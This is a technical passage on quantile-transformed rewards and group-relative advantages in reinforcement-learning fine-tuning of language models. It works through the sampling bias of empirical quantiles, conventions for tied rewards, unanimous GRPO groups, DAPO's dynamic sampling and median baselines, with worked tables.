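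Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, count the reference samples that score strictly lower and take the logarithm of their share. They call the result a biased but consistent estimator, meaning that its error vanishes as the number of samples grows. Their full objective remains finite at zero, because it uses the exact probability that best-of-N returns a response:

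$$\pi_{\mathrm{bon}}(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\binom{N}{i}F(y)^{N-i}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{i}$$

where F(y) is the probability that a reference response scores strictly lower. If the estimate of F is zero, only the last term remains, which is the probability that all N draws are this very response. That avoids infinity but leaves an extreme penalty. Take N = 4, a response to which the reference policy gives probability e⁻⁵⁰, and 16 samples. At the start of training, the reward log π_bon − log π_θ is about −7 if one sample scores lower and −150 if none does. A single sample thus changes the reward by more than 140. The simpler lower bound that Amini and colleagues also derive contains (N − 1) log F and has no such floor.

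Sessa and colleagues are less clear about how they handle an empirical quantile of zero. When they describe their method with 16 samples, they give the reward as the quantile itself, but elsewhere in the paper the same symbol stands for its logarithm. If the reward is the quantile itself, a zero causes no problem, but it is not the reward that leads to best-of-N.

Their practical algorithm, J-BOND, draws only two samples, from a slowly updated copy of the model called the anchor. With so few samples they consider the logarithm too noisy to be informative. They replace it with a reward of −log 16 if the response is worse than both samples, and 0 otherwise. The average of this reward is −log(16)(1 − q)², which they calibrated to equal log q at the median:

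| True quantile q | log q | Average J-BOND reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −3.00 | −2.50 |
| 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.25 |
| 0.25 | −1.39 | −1.56 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.75 | −0.29 | −0.17 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The replacement matches the logarithm well from about q = 0.1 to the median. Above the median it is too flat, and its slope falls to zero at q = 1, where the logarithm has a slope of 1. The moving anchor compensates for this because, as the anchor improves, responses that were once near the top of the scale return to the middle.

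Sessa and colleagues also tried estimating the quantile with a second language model. They trained it, using one reference sample per prompt, to predict whether that sample would score no higher than the response. The predicted probability need not be a multiple of 1/n and is normally above zero, so its logarithm is finite. On summarization, policies trained this way came about as close to the best-of-N distribution as those trained with sampled quantiles.

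Counting a response among its own reference samples also prevents an estimated quantile of zero, since the estimate is then at least 1/n, but it makes the log score saturate at the bottom. With 16 samples, every response below about the fifth percentile tends to score near log(1/16) = −2.8, whether its true log-quantile is −3 or −7.

Another solution is to drop the logarithm. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) do this in *Faster WIND* because the logarithm's nonlinearity makes estimation difficult. They train on the win rate with a squared loss. The conditional mean minimizes a squared loss, so noisy wins and losses give the correct win rate on average, and two responses per prompt suffice. They prove that their alternative to repeated best-of-N has a nearby solution when β is small. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their method scored 77.2 per cent on a test of school mathematics after three rounds,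 against 76.1 per cent for a variant of J-BOND. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the logarithm. In preliminary experiments, Matrenok and colleagues found that the logarithm slightly reduced their method's performance.

### The exponential

Balashankar and colleagues transform the quantile for a different purpose. They expect users to sample several responses and keep the best, so they want training to reward exceptional responses more than merely good ones. For best-of-4 they use exp(10q). The average of this reward over draws of n samples follows from the binomial law:

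$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{10\hat q}\right]=\left(1-q+q\,e^{10/n}\right)^n$$

At the median, this exceeds the population value by a factor of 4.35 with eight samples and 1.13 with 100. At q = 1 there is no excess, because such a response always beats every sample. The next table divides all values by e¹⁰, so that the maximum is 1:

| True quantile q | Population value | Average, n = 100 | Average, n = 8 |
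|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.029 |
| 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With eight samples, the reward gap between a response at the 0.99 quantile and one at the 0.90 quantile shrinks from 0.54 to 0.39. Rewards in the middle of the scale are inflated by the largest proportion, but they are so small that this hardly affects training. The smaller gap at the top matters more because it weakens the preference that the transformation was meant to create.

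The noise is even larger. On the same scale, a response at the 0.90 quantile should receive 0.37, but with eight samples it receives 1 in 43 per cent of draws and at most 0.29 in the rest. Beating one more sample multiplies the reward by 3.5. With the 100 samples that Balashankar and colleagues draw, the factor is 1.1 and top responses keep nearly all of their average lead, so this bias has little effect on their results.

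A steeper exponential would need more samples to keep the bias the same. For exp(tq), the inflation factor is approximately exp(t²q(1 − q)/(2n)), so doubling t quadruples the number needed. At the median with 100 samples, the factor is 1.03 for t = 5, 1.13 for t = 10 and 1.65 for t = 20. Balashankar and colleagues found t = 5 better for best-of-2 and t = 10 better for best-of-4.

For safety training, they reverse the transformation and use −exp(−10q). An attacker who tries a prompt repeatedly benefits from the worst response, so the penalty concentrates on the lowest quantiles. The errors mirror those in the table. With eight samples, the average penalty at q = 0.1 is 0.55 of the maximum instead of 0.37, and the very worst responses stand out less than intended.

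### Division by β

Even an untransformed quantile reward is exponentiated, because the optimum of the KL-penalized objective weights each response by exp(R/β). An error of δ in the reward gap between two responses therefore multiplies the target ratio of their probabilities by exp(δ/β). The smallest possible change in an empirical gap is 1/n, which occurs when one reference sample moves from outside the two responses to between them. With 20 samples, this changes the target ratio by a factor of 1.6 at β = 0.1, about 150 at β = 0.01 and 17 million at β = 0.003. With 100 samples, the factors are 1.1, 2.7 and 28. A single sample's influence is moderate only if n is at least comparable to 1/β.

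The reward's scale also matters, because exp(10q) has a slope of about 220,000 at q = 1. Balashankar and colleagues tried β from 0.01 to 0.09, and a penalty that weak would hardly restrain the model unless the implementation also rescales the reward.

In best-of-N distillation, the target weights each response by q^(N−1), so β equals 1/(N − 1) and raising N is equivalent to lowering β. Sessa and colleagues point out that a larger N makes the target more sensitive to errors in the quantile. Suppose a median response gets an empirical quantile of 0.625, one standard deviation too high with 16 samples. Its weight is then too large by a factor of 1.25 for N = 2, 4.8 for N = 8 and 28 for N = 16. This sensitivity is one of their reasons for keeping N small and repeating the procedure with a moving anchor. Applying best-of-2 to a model that already imitates best-of-2 gives best-of-4, and each further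 round doubles N.

Whether the exponential also creates bias depends on whether the model fits each prompt's stored scores exactly or averages over them. At β = 0.1 the target weight is exp(10q), so the table above also describes its average before normalization. A model that fits every prompt's scores exactly will have these inflated weights. But in the least-squares method of Matrenok and colleagues, the quantile enters linearly, so if the model averages over many draws or many similar prompts, the errors cancel before the exponential applies.

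These factors describe the target of training, which a model trained with small β rarely reaches. Matrenok and colleagues got their best chat results at β = 0.0003, where a quantile shift of one sample in 100 changes the target ratio by a factor of about 10¹⁴. They observed that training with small β improves the model rapidly and then degrades it sharply, which they attribute to probability moving to responses outside the training data. Sampling error in the quantiles could also contribute.

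### Estimating the normalizing constant

Matrenok and colleagues chose quantile rewards largely to avoid estimating the normalizing constant Z, which sets the threshold in their least-squares method. They compare the error in β log Z for raw rewards to the error in the quantile when Z is known exactly.

For a raw reward, Z is the average of exp(R/β) over reference responses, and the natural estimate is the average over n samples. If the rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, then for very large n

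$$\mathrm{SD}(\beta\log\hat Z)\approx\frac{\beta}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{e^{\sigma^2/\beta^2}-1}$$

With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential is e¹⁰⁰, which is where the paper's figure of 10⁴⁰ samples per prompt comes from (e¹⁰⁰ is closer to 3 × 10⁴³). By contrast, ten samples are enough to keep the standard deviation of the empirical quantile to at most 0.16.

The number is enormous because rare, very high rewards dominate the average. Half of Z comes from rewards more than ten standard deviations above the mean, which occur about once in 10²³ responses. Around 10²³ samples would therefore give Z to within a factor of roughly two. That is far fewer than the variance formula suggests, but still too many to draw.

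The formula also doesn't apply at realistic sample sizes, since it holds only when n is much larger than e¹⁰⁰. With ten samples, β log Ẑ must lie between the largest reward minus 0.23 and the largest reward itself. The largest of ten standard normal values has a mean of 1.54 and a standard deviation of 0.59. The estimate is therefore around 1.4, give or take 0.6, while the true value is 5, so the main error at practical sample sizes is a large downward bias.

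The comparison also depends on giving both rewards the same β. Quantile rewards have a standard deviation of 0.29 under the reference policy, so β = 0.1 is about a third of their spread but only a tenth of the raw rewards' spread. If β is a third of the spread in both cases, reducing the noise to the size of β takes roughly 4,000 samples for the raw constant and at most 25 for the quantile. This fairer comparison reduces the quantile's advantage from a factor of 10⁴⁰ to a factor of more than a hundred.

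*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses a method that estimates the constant from samples. The estimation error is the same for all responses to a prompt, and it biases the gradient in proportion to the error's average. This bias approaches zero as the number of samples grows. Reusing the reference samples for training adds a second error, because each response then influences its own threshold. Leaving each response out of the estimate used for its own threshold removes the second error but not the first bias, which comes from the logarithm.

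### The exact constant with one or three samples

The exact constant β(exp(1/β) − 1) assumes that the quantiles of reference responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. True quantiles are, but empirical ones take only the n + 1 values 0, 1/n, …, 1. With continuous rewards, a fresh reference response is equally likely to have any rank among the n samples, so each value has probability 1/(n + 1). The average normalizing constant for the empirical scores is then

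$$Z_n=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n}\exp\left(\frac{k}{n\beta}\right)$$

This calculation goes beyond the paper's own analysis, which treats discrete rewards but not small sample sizes. At β = 0.1 it gives:

| Reference samples n | β log Zₙ | Zₙ divided by the exact constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| Infinitely many | 0.77 | 1 |

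The last column is the sum of the method's target probabilities for the model's responses, averaged over draws. It should be 1. With a single reference sample, the target for every response that beats the sample is ten times its probability under the reference policy, and the target for every other response is about 2,200 times smaller than its reference probability. If the sample is a median response, half of all reference responses beat it, and their targets add up to 5. If the sample is at the 99th percentile, the targets add up to 0.1. They add up to about 1 only when the sample is close to the 90th percentile.

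With one sample, half of the reference responses initially become more likely, instead of the intended 23 per cent. Replacing the exact constant with Z₁ would raise the threshold from 0.77 to 0.93. The same responses would still become more likely, because their score of 1 exceeds both thresholds, but the initial upward push on them would be about a third as strong, because their distance from the threshold would fall from 0.23 to 0.07.

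But Z₁ is not always a better choice than the exact constant. If the model effectively averages the scores over many draws, each response's average score is its true quantile, and the exact constant leads to the intended policy. The mismatch matters to the extent that the model fits each prompt's individual scores. In that case, the correct constant would depend on the particular samples, while Zₙ only averages over them.

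The mismatch grows as β falls. When n is much smaller than 1/β, the ratio in the last column is approximately 1/((n + 1)β). With one sample and β = 0.0003, it is about 1,700. No model can match such targets across all responses. Matrenok and colleagues still got strong results with a single reference sample on one of their chat datasets, where the training responses came from a more capable model. Least-squares training only has to move the probabilities of those responses in the right direction, and it can stop long before the impossible totals limit it.

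## Ties in rewards and ties created by sampling

Two responses to a prompt get the same score if their rewards are equal, which is a true tie. They can also get the same score when their rewards differ but no reference sample falls between them, so the empirical quantile can't separate them. Drawing more samples removes these sampling-created ties but not true ties.

If the true quantiles of two responses differ by Δ, each reference sample misses the gap between them with probability 1 − Δ. All n samples miss it with probability

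$$\Pr[\text{same score}]=(1-\Delta)^n$$

For Δ = 0.1, this probability is 0.90 with one sample, 0.43 with eight and 0.12 with 20. If two responses are drawn at random from the reference policy, sampling creates a tie between them with probability 2/(n + 2), which is the chance that two given responses are adjacent when n + 2 responses are placed in random order. This is 0.67 with one sample, 0.20 with eight and 0.02 with 100.

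True ties depend on how finely the reward distinguishes responses. A verifier gives only two verdicts. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to grade a solution's reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1 against a rubric. Reward models give finer scores, but computers round them. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the only values between 2 and 4 are multiples of 1/64. If the rewards in the earlier example had this precision, two random responses would tie less than 1 per cent of the time.

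### Conventions for true ties

The true quantile counts the reference responses that score at or below the response being judged. With true ties, this quantile, q_≤, is larger than the one that counts only responses strictly below:

$$q_{<}=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[R(x,y')<R(x,y)]$$

The difference between q_≤ and q_< is the probability that a reference response has exactly the same reward. A third convention counts each tie as half a win, which gives the average of the two. A fourth breaks ties at random, which spreads the scores of tied responses evenly between q_< and q_≤.

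Matrenok and colleagues count the samples whose reward is at or below the one being ranked, as do Sessa and colleagues when they estimate quantiles. Amini and colleagues count only the samples strictly below it, and Balashankar and colleagues count each tie as half. The choice hardly matters for a reward model with almost no ties, but with a verifier it can determine which prompts the model being trained learns from.

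### The pass-or-fail case

Let p_ref be the reference policy's success rate on a prompt, which equals the current model's success rate p when training starts. The share of reference responses strictly below a failing response is 0, and the share at or below it is 1 − p_ref. For a passing response, these shares are 1 − p_ref and 1. The last two columns of the table give the success rate at the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective with β = 0.1, which multiplies the odds of passing by exp(gap/β).

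| Convention | Score of a fail | Score of a pass | Gap | Optimum if p_ref = 0.05 | Optimum if p_ref = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or below | 1 − p_ref | 1 | p_ref | 8% | above 99.99% |
| Strictly below | 0 | 1 − p_ref | 1 − p_ref | 99.9% | 97% |
| Ties as half | (1 − p_ref)/2 | 1 − p_ref/2 | 1/2 | 89% | 99.96% |

In a policy gradient, the average update for a prompt is the gradient of its success rate multiplied by the gap. Counting at or below therefore gives easy prompts more weight, counting strictly below gives hard prompts more weight, and counting ties as half gives all prompts equal weight. These effects would occur even without sampling error. On the hard prompt in the table, the optimal policy passes either 8 per cent of the time or almost always, depending only on how ties are counted.

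With n reference samples, the share that pass replaces p_ref. If a prompt has a success rate of 5 per cent, all eight samples fail in 66 per cent of draws. In those draws, counting the reference samples with rewards at or below a response's own gives passes and fails the same score of 1, so neither is preferred. Counting only the samples strictly below gives passes and fails the largest possible gap.

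Counting ties as half makes the gap exactly 1/2 in every draw, even with a single sample. Sampling error then shifts all scores for the prompt by the same amount, and subtracting the prompt's average score removes that shift. The quantile step only halves the reward here, so training on the raw verdict with twice the β leads to the same optimum.

Ties also matter for best-of-N distillation. Sessa and colleagues prove that best-of-N returns a response with probability

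$$\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,q_{\le}^{\,N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{q_{<}}{q_{\le}}\right)^{i-1}$$

The sum corrects for ties and lies between 1 and N. With continuous rewards it equals N for every response, so it cancels. The paper's training reward omits this correction because it made little difference in experiments with a reward model.

The correction would make a large difference with a verifier. The sum is 1 for a fail and (1 − (1 − p_ref)^N)/p_ref for a pass, which is close to N on hard prompts. If the reference policy passes 5 per cent of the time, the best of eight responses passes 34 per cent of the time. Without the correction, the optimal policy passes only 7 per cent of the time.

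With pass-or-fail rewards, J-BOND applies its penalty of log 16 only when the response fails and both anchor samples pass, so the average gap between passing and failing responses is log(16) times the square of the anchor's success rate. The gap is 2.5 when that rate is 95 per cent and 0.007 when it is 5 per cent. Another part of J-BOND's loss trains the model to imitate the better of the two anchor samples, which still favours passes on hard prompts.

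### Why ties break the uniform distribution

The quantiles of reference responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 only if the reward distribution has no jumps. With pass-or-fail rewards and the at-or-below count, the only possible scores are 1 − p_ref and 1. More generally, the average at-or-below quantile of a reference response is 1/2 plus half the probability that two reference responses tie. For a pass-or-fail prompt with a success rate of one half, the average is 0.75. Counting ties as half restores the average of 1/2, but the distribution still has only two values. Balashankar and colleagues assume distinct rewards when they prove uniformity, although their algorithm runs without that assumption.

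Ties therefore undermine the exact normalizing constant of Matrenok and colleagues, which sets the threshold of 0.77 at β = 0.1. A failing response scores 1 − p_ref, which is above that threshold on every prompt with a success rate below 23 per cent. If the constant were used with a verifier, the first updates on these hard prompts would raise the probability of both failing and passing responses.

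For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues replace the constant with an estimate. Let r₁ < … < r_K be the possible rewards and P̂ᵢ the share of reference samples with reward rᵢ. For the untransformed quantile the estimate is

$$\hat Z(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\hat P_i\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{j\le i}\hat P_j\right)$$

The inner sum is the at-or-below quantile of reward rᵢ, so the formula averages exp(q/β) over the values that the quantile can take. With exact probabilities and a success rate of 5 per cent, the formula gives a threshold of 0.953. A fail scores 0.95 and a pass scores 1, so only passes exceed the threshold and become more likely.

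The estimate has its own sampling error, and Matrenok and colleagues leave open how large its effect is, but the extreme cases can be worked out. If no reference sample passes, every score and the threshold equal 1, and the prompt initially produces no update. At a success rate of 5 per cent, this happens in 36 per cent of draws of 20 samples. If every reference sample passes, a pass scores 1, a fail scores 0, and the threshold is again 1. Training then strongly lowers the probability of failing responses, while passing responses initially produce no update.

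Some rewards are hard to classify as discrete or continuous. Matrenok and colleagues trained a model on LeetCode programming problems. The reward was the share of test cases passed, which they treated as continuous. Programs that crash fail every test, so many responses can tie at zero. If more than 77 per cent of reference programs for a problem failed every test, these failures would score above the threshold at β = 0.1. Despite this approximation, their method reached a pass rate of 32.7 per cent, against 30.2 per cent for the best of the other methods they tried.

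### Averaging over the tied interval

Evolution strategies faced the same problem earlier. These optimization algorithms sample candidate solutions from a probability distribution, rank them, and shift the distribution toward the best. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) gives tied candidates the average score over the whole interval of quantiles that they occupy. For a transformation f, and with higher rewards counting as better, the score is

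$$W(y)=\frac{1}{q_{\le}-q_{<}}\int_{q_{<}}^{q_{\le}}f(u)\,du$$

Without ties, this is f(q). The average score over the sampling distribution equals the integral of f from 0 to 1, however many ties there are.

If f leaves the quantile unchanged, the rule is the same as counting ties as half. If f is curved, the order of averaging and transforming matters. For example, when f is exp(10q) divided by its maximum and the prompt's success rate is one half, averaging f over the tied interval gives a pass 0.20. Counting ties as half and then transforming, as Balashankar and colleagues do, gives it 0.08, and counting all responses at or below it gives 1. When f is the logarithm, a fail gets log(1 − p_ref) − 1 from averaging over the interval, but minus infinity from counting only responses strictly below it.

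In the sample version, the algorithm ranks N candidates against one another. Without ties, a candidate's quantile is the number of strictly worse candidates plus 1/2, divided by N. Tied candidates each get their average score over all orderings of the tied group. The added 1/2 counts the candidate as tied with itself. It keeps the logarithm finite, since the lowest possible quantile is 1/(2N), and it halves the largest bias caused by including a response in the sample it is ranked against. The average error is (1/2 − q)/N instead of (1 − q)/N, where q is the true quantile, so estimates are pulled slightly toward 1/2.

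Interval averaging could also make the constant of Matrenok and colleagues correct again, without estimating a new one. It weights tied responses by the average of exp(u/β) over their interval, so the weights of all reference responses again average to β(exp(1/β) − 1), whatever the pattern of ties. On a prompt with a 5 per cent success rate and β = 0.1, the resulting optimal policy passes 39 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the at-or-below count and 89 per cent for counting ties as half.

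Breaking ties at random gives the same 39 per cent if each response permanently keeps one random number. The optimum then also arbitrarily weights some passing responses up to 148 times as heavily as others on a prompt with a success rate of one half. Drawing new random numbers for every comparison avoids this, because the scores then average to what they would be if each tie counted as half.

### Groups in which every reward ties

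Group methods such as GRPO use rewards rather than ranks, so they need no convention for a tie between two responses. When all G rewards are equal, however, every advantage is zero (for the standardized advantage, by convention), and the rewards produce no update. (Continuous rewards rarely tie exactly, but dividing by a tiny standard deviation can turn near-ties into large advantages.)

With pass-or-fail rewards and independent responses, a group is unanimous with probability

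$$\Pr[\text{unanimous}]=p^G+(1-p)^G$$

If each response independently succeeds with probability p, all G responses in a group receive the same pass/fail reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For G = 8, this is below 1 per cent at a success rate of 50 per cent, 66 per cent at 5 per cent and 92 per cent at 1 per cent. The rewards in such a group are true ties, but they usually arise by chance from sampling few responses. Unless p is exactly 0 or 1, a large enough group would almost certainly contain both successes and failures.

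A finer reward scale reduces ties only if responses are spread across its levels. The probability that all G responses in a group get the same reward is the sum of the G-th powers of the levels' probabilities. For a three-level rubric and G = 8, this is 0.05 per cent if the levels are equally common, but 43 per cent if nine in ten responses get the top grade.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. For each problem, the dataset records how often the model Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 64 attempts. They also drew groups directly from the recorded attempts:

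| Group size G | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous groups, formula | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |
| Unanimous groups, direct count | 59% | 43% | 30% | – | 11% |

The last entry follows from the data, since all 64 attempts had the same result on 11.2 per cent of the problems (4.0 per cent were never solved and 7.2 per cent were always solved). The direct counts are more accurate because any eight of the 64 independent attempts form a fair sample of eight. The formula treats each measured solve rate as exact, so it overstates how often all G attempts have the same result, slightly at G = 8 and considerably at G = 64.

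Bay and Yearick overstate their result when they describe the 11.2 per cent as irreducible, meaning that no group size would produce a mixed group on these problems. A problem with a true success rate of 1 per cent has a 53 per cent chance of no success in 64 attempts, so some of the problems that look impossible would occasionally produce a success in larger groups.

The share of unanimous groups also changes as the model learns. Tan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, pass-or-fail rewards and groups of eight. The share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 per cent, as more groups contained only correct responses. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3 per cent and then fell to 43.0.

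Tan and colleagues then added a separate rubric-based advantage that compares correct responses only with one another. It kept the zero-advantage share near 44 per cent, and accuracy reached 51.3 per cent. To test whether breaking the ties was enough by itself, they replaced the rubric's grades with random scores. This did worse than plain GRPO, so the improvement came from the information in the grades, not merely from a nonzero update.

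### Discarding and replacing unanimous groups

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a large open-source training system, handles unanimous groups with *dynamic sampling*. The system draws a batch of prompts, generates 16 responses to each and checks the answers. It discards every prompt whose responses are all correct or all wrong and puts the rest in a buffer. It repeats this process until the buffer holds at least 512 prompts, then computes standardized advantages and updates the model.

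The purpose is to keep the number of informative prompts constant. If 44 per cent of the groups in an ordinary batch are unanimous, they shrink the average gradient by 44 per cent. They also raise its noise relative to its size by about a third, because fewer prompts contribute. *DAPO* uses the AdamW optimizer, which adapts its steps to the typical size of the gradient and so largely compensates for the shrinkage, which probably leaves the extra noise as the greater problem.

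In *DAPO*, adding dynamic sampling raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50 per cent. It was the last of several changes that together raised the score from 30 per cent, so its benefit without the others is unknown. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found no such benefit with groups of eight. Dynamic sampling increased the computing time per step by more than 25 per cent, and accuracy after the peak was lower than without it. The paper attributes this to filtering, which it says can remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones to compare. That doesn't describe the rule in *DAPO*, which keeps or discards whole groups.

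If the share of unanimous groups is u, the system must generate 1/(1 − u) groups for each mixed group it keeps, which is 1.8 at 44 per cent and 3.2 at 69 per cent. Bay and Yearick measured a factor of 3.5 in a simulation with 6,000 prompts. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for Chinese school mathematics, reports 3 to 9 times as many samples per batch. Some of the extra samples were mixed groups that did not fit in the batch, and the developers saved these for the next step. Extra samples need not lengthen training in proportion, because a few very long responses often determine how long generation takes.

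*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that dynamic sampling biases training toward prompts of medium difficulty, since very hard and very easy prompts rarely produce mixed groups. The tilt is real, but GRPO without dynamic sampling has it too. A unanimous group contributes nothing whether the system discards it or keeps it. For a given model, replacing such groups therefore makes the average update larger and less noisy without changing its direction, provided that each prompt counts equally and there is no KL penalty. (With a penalty, unanimous groups would still pull the model toward the reference policy.)

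Looking only at the groups that remain can still mislead. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) reports that dynamic sampling amplifies the average advantage of wrong answers on hard prompts far more than that of right ones. Dynamic sampling also does not help the model with the hard prompts that are discarded, because it moves on to other prompts instead of generating more responses to the same one. At a success rate of 1 per cent, all 16 responses in a group are still wrong 85 per cent of the time.

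## Noise in the mean and spread of a small group

A group with mixed rewards produces an update, but its mean and standard deviation come from only a few rewards. An error in the mean shifts every advantage in the group by the same amount and can turn a positive advantage into a negative one. An error in the standard deviation doesn't change any signs, but it makes all the advantages too large or too small by the same factor.

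### How one groupmate flips a sign

In the earlier example, rewards for the prompt have mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.8. If a response with reward 2.6 is in a group of four and the other three score 2.1, 2.3 and 2.4, the group mean is 2.35 and the response has a mean-centred advantage of +0.25. If the 2.4 is replaced by an unusually good 3.8, the mean rises to 2.70 and the same response gets −0.10. The update then makes the response less likely, although it is the second best of the four and well above the model's average. In a group of eight, the same replacement would move the mean by 0.18 instead of 0.35.

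The sign of an advantage depends on whether the response beats the average of the other G − 1. If rewards are normally distributed, the probability that this sign differs from the sign of the population value is

$$\Pr[\text{flip}]=\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{\sqrt G}$$

Flips mostly affect responses close to the mean, whose advantages should be small anyway. The last column of the table gives the sum of the absolute population advantages of the flipped responses as a fraction of the total for all responses.

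| Group size G | Responses with the wrong sign | Their share of total advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 15% |
| 4 | 17% | 7% |
| 8 | 12% | 3% |
| 16 | 8% | 2% |

With the mean-centred advantage, the response with reward 2.6 still gets a positive advantage on average over many groups, so these sign flips slow training but don't change its direction. Flips require at least three reward levels. With pass-or-fail rewards, the mean of a mixed group lies strictly between 0 and 1, so a pass always scores above it and a fail below.

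### The median as a baseline

In *MC-GRPO*, Kim (2026) measured flips on mathematics problems with three language models. Kim generated 128 responses to each of 250 prompts and took the sign of each advantage in the full group as correct. Kim then drew random subsets of two, four and eight responses, used each subset's mean as the baseline, and counted how often the sign changed. Flips were most common with two and four responses. A median baseline produced fewer flips, and Kim reports the largest improvements at these two sizes. However, the median of two numbers is usually defined as their mean, so the improvement at size two must depend on another convention, such as taking the lower value.

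To test whether wrong signs harm training, Kim trained Qwen3-1.7B with groups of eight on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and reversed the signs of a random fraction of the advantages. Accuracy fell steadily as the fraction grew, and reversing 5 per cent of the signs lowered it by about 4 percentage points. Sign errors caused by a noisy mean are probably less harmful than this suggests, because they mostly affect small advantages and leave the direction of the average update intact. Random reversal affects large advantages as often as small ones and shrinks the average update.

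Kim's method, MC-GRPO, draws one extra response to make the group size odd. It subtracts the median reward and divides by the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the rewards from that median. It then drops the median response, whose advantage is zero, leaving G responses for the update. Outliers have little effect on a median. In the group of four above, replacing 2.4 with 3.8 moves the median only from 2.35 to 2.45, and the response with reward 2.6 keeps a positive advantage.

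The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K. The middle column is a control that also draws an extra response, but it keeps the mean and drops the response with the smallest advantage.

| Responses used per update | GRPO | GRPO with an extra response | MC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.9% | 79.7% | 83.5% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 84.5% | 83.3% | 84.6% |

The control suggests that the extra response doesn't explain the gain. The comparison in the top row may be unequal, though, because the MC-GRPO run has four generated responses according to Kim's main results, while the control has three. Across five combinations of model and dataset, MC-GRPO gained 1.4 to 4.6 points with two responses, 2.2 to 2.7 with four, and 0 to 2.6 with eight.

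Kim also put the median into Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by a measure of spread, so only the baseline changed. The gains with two responses were 3.2 to 6.2 points. Kim doesn't report the spread across repeated runs. On a test of 500 problems, such as the one used for three of the models, chance can move an accuracy by about two points. But the median did better in 44 of 45 comparisons, which is hard to explain by chance.

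Fewer flips may be only part of the reason. Kim's GSM8K reward has three levels, for an exact match, the right number in another form, and a wrong answer. When more than half of a group has the same reward, that reward is the median, and all those responses get an advantage of zero. Training then reinforces only the rare successes on hard prompts and discourages only the rare failures on easy ones. The median absolute deviation is also zero in such a group, so the formula divides by the tiny constant that Kim added to avoid dividing by zero, which gives the other responses enormous advantages unless a later step limits them. The median also depends on the response being scored, so unlike a leave-one-out mean, it can change the average update.

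### The error in 1/s

Dividing by a noisy standard deviation s is riskier than subtracting a noisy mean, because when s is small, a small error in it changes 1/s a lot. The size of the effect depends slightly on whether s is computed with the population formula, which divides by G, or the sample formula, which divides by G − 1 and is the default in PyTorch.

For normally distributed rewards and the sample formula, (G − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of G − 1 squared standard normal variables. Averaging the reciprocal of its square root gives

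$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{s}\right]=\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{G-1}{2}}\;\frac{\Gamma\left(\frac{G-2}{2}\right)}{\Gamma\left(\frac{G-1}{2}\right)}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The population formula makes s smaller and multiplies this average by √(G/(G − 1)).

| Group size G | Average of σ/s, sample formula | Average of σ/s, population formula | Middle 90% of σ/s, sample formula |
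|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | infinite | infinite | 0.51 to 16 |
| 3 | 1.77 | 2.17 | 0.58 to 4.4 |
| 4 | 1.38 | 1.60 | 0.62 to 2.9 |
| 8 | 1.13 | 1.20 | 0.71 to 1.8 |
| 16 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.77 to 1.4 |

The average of 1/s is infinite at G = 2 because the two rewards can be arbitrarily close together, and 1/s grows as fast as the probability of such a small gap shrinks.

These figures describe the factor that multiplies the reward gaps, not the size of the advantages, because a group with a small s also has small gaps. With the population formula, the squares of a group's standardized advantages always average 1. A group whose rewards happen to fall close together therefore gets as much total weight as one whose rewards are far apart, although its rewards are weaker evidence of which responses are better.

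This equal weighting loses a moderate amount of information. Suppose that, on one prompt, the useful part of each response's gradient is proportional to its reward, and the rest is much larger independent noise. Dividing by s instead of the true σ then loses as much information as discarding 36 per cent of the groups at G = 2, 15 per cent at G = 4 and 7 per cent at G = 8.

### A ceiling on standardized advantages

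A standardized advantage also has a hard upper limit. Let d be one response's distance from the group mean. Deviations from a mean sum to zero, so those of the other G − 1 responses sum to −d. Their squares add up to at least d²/(G − 1), which happens when the other rewards are all equal. With the population formula this gives

$$Gs^2\ \ge\ d^2+\frac{d^2}{G-1}=\frac{G}{G-1}\,d^2\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad\frac{|d|}{s}\le\sqrt{G-1}$$

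With the sample formula, the limit is (G − 1)/√G. For groups of 4, 8 and 16, the limits are 1.73, 2.65 and 3.87 with the population formula, and 1.50, 2.47 and 3.75 with the sample formula.

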